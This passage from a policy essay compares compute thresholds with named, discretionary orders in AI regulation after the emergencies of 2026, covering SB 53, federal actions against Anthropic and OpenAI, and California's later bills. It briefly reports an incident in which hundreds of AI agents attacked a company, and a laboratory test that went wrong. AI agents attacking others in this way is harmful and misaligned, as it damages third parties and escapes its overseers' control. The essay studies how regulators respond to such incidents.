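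| Federal early-access order | June | Order, voluntary for companies | The most capable models, before release | Criteria not public | Give the government access up to 30 days early |
| Action against Anthropic | 12 June to 1 July | Binding, now ended | Two models | Named; any test not public | Withdraw the models |
| Sanders-Casar bill | September | Bill | Superintelligence and listed traits | Judged | Ban on such systems |
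| Newsom's order | 18 September | Order in force | State agencies | Named | Develop rules, speed up audit laws |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Six companies | Named | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | Pending | One company | Named, on judged grounds | Change practices and pay penalties, if the state wins |
| California's recommendations | 18 November | Proposal | All AI companies, for baseline standards | Broad class, no number | State standards, independent tests, emergency shutdown |
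| Bonta-Becker bill | 7 December | Bill | The five fastest-moving laboratories | Not yet specified | Countable cap on compute share, waiting period, monthly reports |

The only compute threshold in the table is in SB 53, which California enacted before the emergencies. The only later measure known to set a numerical limit on computing is the Bonta-Becker bill, which is not yet law. The measure that most directly stopped a company from offering its models identified them by name.

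This counts against premise 2 more strongly than the cases from finance and public health did, because it allows a comparison with calmer years. In those years, officials wrote compute thresholds into President Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and the laws of three states. After the emergencies of 2026, they mostly used names, broad standards and agreements. Urgency coincided with fewer numerical triggers, even though officials could easily have copied the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations from existing law.

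The comparison has weaknesses. The earlier laws are well known partly because they contain thresholds, and a full list of calm-period measures would also include named orders and private agreements. At the federal level, the president's habits may matter more than the emergency, since Davidoff Solomon and Zaring had described him making deals with individual companies even before he first took office. If the Commerce Department used a secret score in June, the table also misclassifies its most important entry.

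California is a better test, because the same governor and largely the same institutions acted before and after July. In calm conditions they chose a compute threshold. After the incident they turned to one company and to general standards, and a numerical cap followed in December, almost five months later. That sequence matches the earlier suggestion that numbers become more attractive once officials have to turn a first response into a lasting rule. But this is only one case, and the emergency may have had nothing to do with the form of the rule. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits" for the bill, and a legislator who wants to slow something down may naturally choose to limit a quantity.

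Release, injury and damage may matter more than any of the numbers. The federal early-access scheme starts from a planned release, and most of SB 53's incident categories require an injury or enormous damage. A distant official can recognise these events without understanding the technology, which makes them highly legible in Scott's sense. But a test that went wrong inside a laboratory produced neither a release nor an injury. Scott's argument therefore seems to apply to using visible events at least as well as to using FLOP.

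### Secret tests and missed dangers

Critics of named orders object mainly to their opacity. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. The difference may have been justified, since the models were not the same, but nobody outside the government can check. Other companies could not tell from the June action what they would have to change to avoid similar treatment. With a published compute threshold, each could at least have calculated whether its model exceeded the limit. A named order also sets no standard for the next model, so officials who are distracted, or on good terms with the developer, can let a similar one through without breaking any rule.

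Defenders of discretion can answer that California's published criteria were useless when they were needed. SB 53 gave companies certainty, but it also gave them a clear way to leave a serious incident unreported. An official with discretion could have demanded a report on 21 July on the sole ground that hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company. The withdrawal order also ended after 19 days, whereas the United States kept its old measure of supercomputer speed for about seven years after clusters made it outdated.

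Because anyone could read SB 53, Arnold and Llerena identified the gap in it within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and by late August OpenAI itself had proposed an amendment. Nobody can check a federal test for gaps this way if its contents are secret. But the gap in SB 53 was still open in November, when wider incident reporting was only a recommendation.

Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the reporting rules and would ask for brief reports on a much wider range of events, including ones that are merely unexpected or that reveal a security failure. Many of these reports would be unimportant, but writing them need not take much work. If OpenAI had written up all 80 of its incidents, at three working days each, one employee could have done it in about a year. The narrow definitions could remain for heavier duties, where applying a rule to the wrong company matters more.

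Action that names particular companies does not have to be secret either. The 2009 bank stress test relied heavily on judgement, but regulators published the method and each bank's results, so outsiders could dispute the regulators' assumptions. Federal officials may have sound security reasons to withhold exactly how a model could help an attacker, but those reasons seem less likely to justify withholding what kind of test they used or whether Anthropic's models had failed one.
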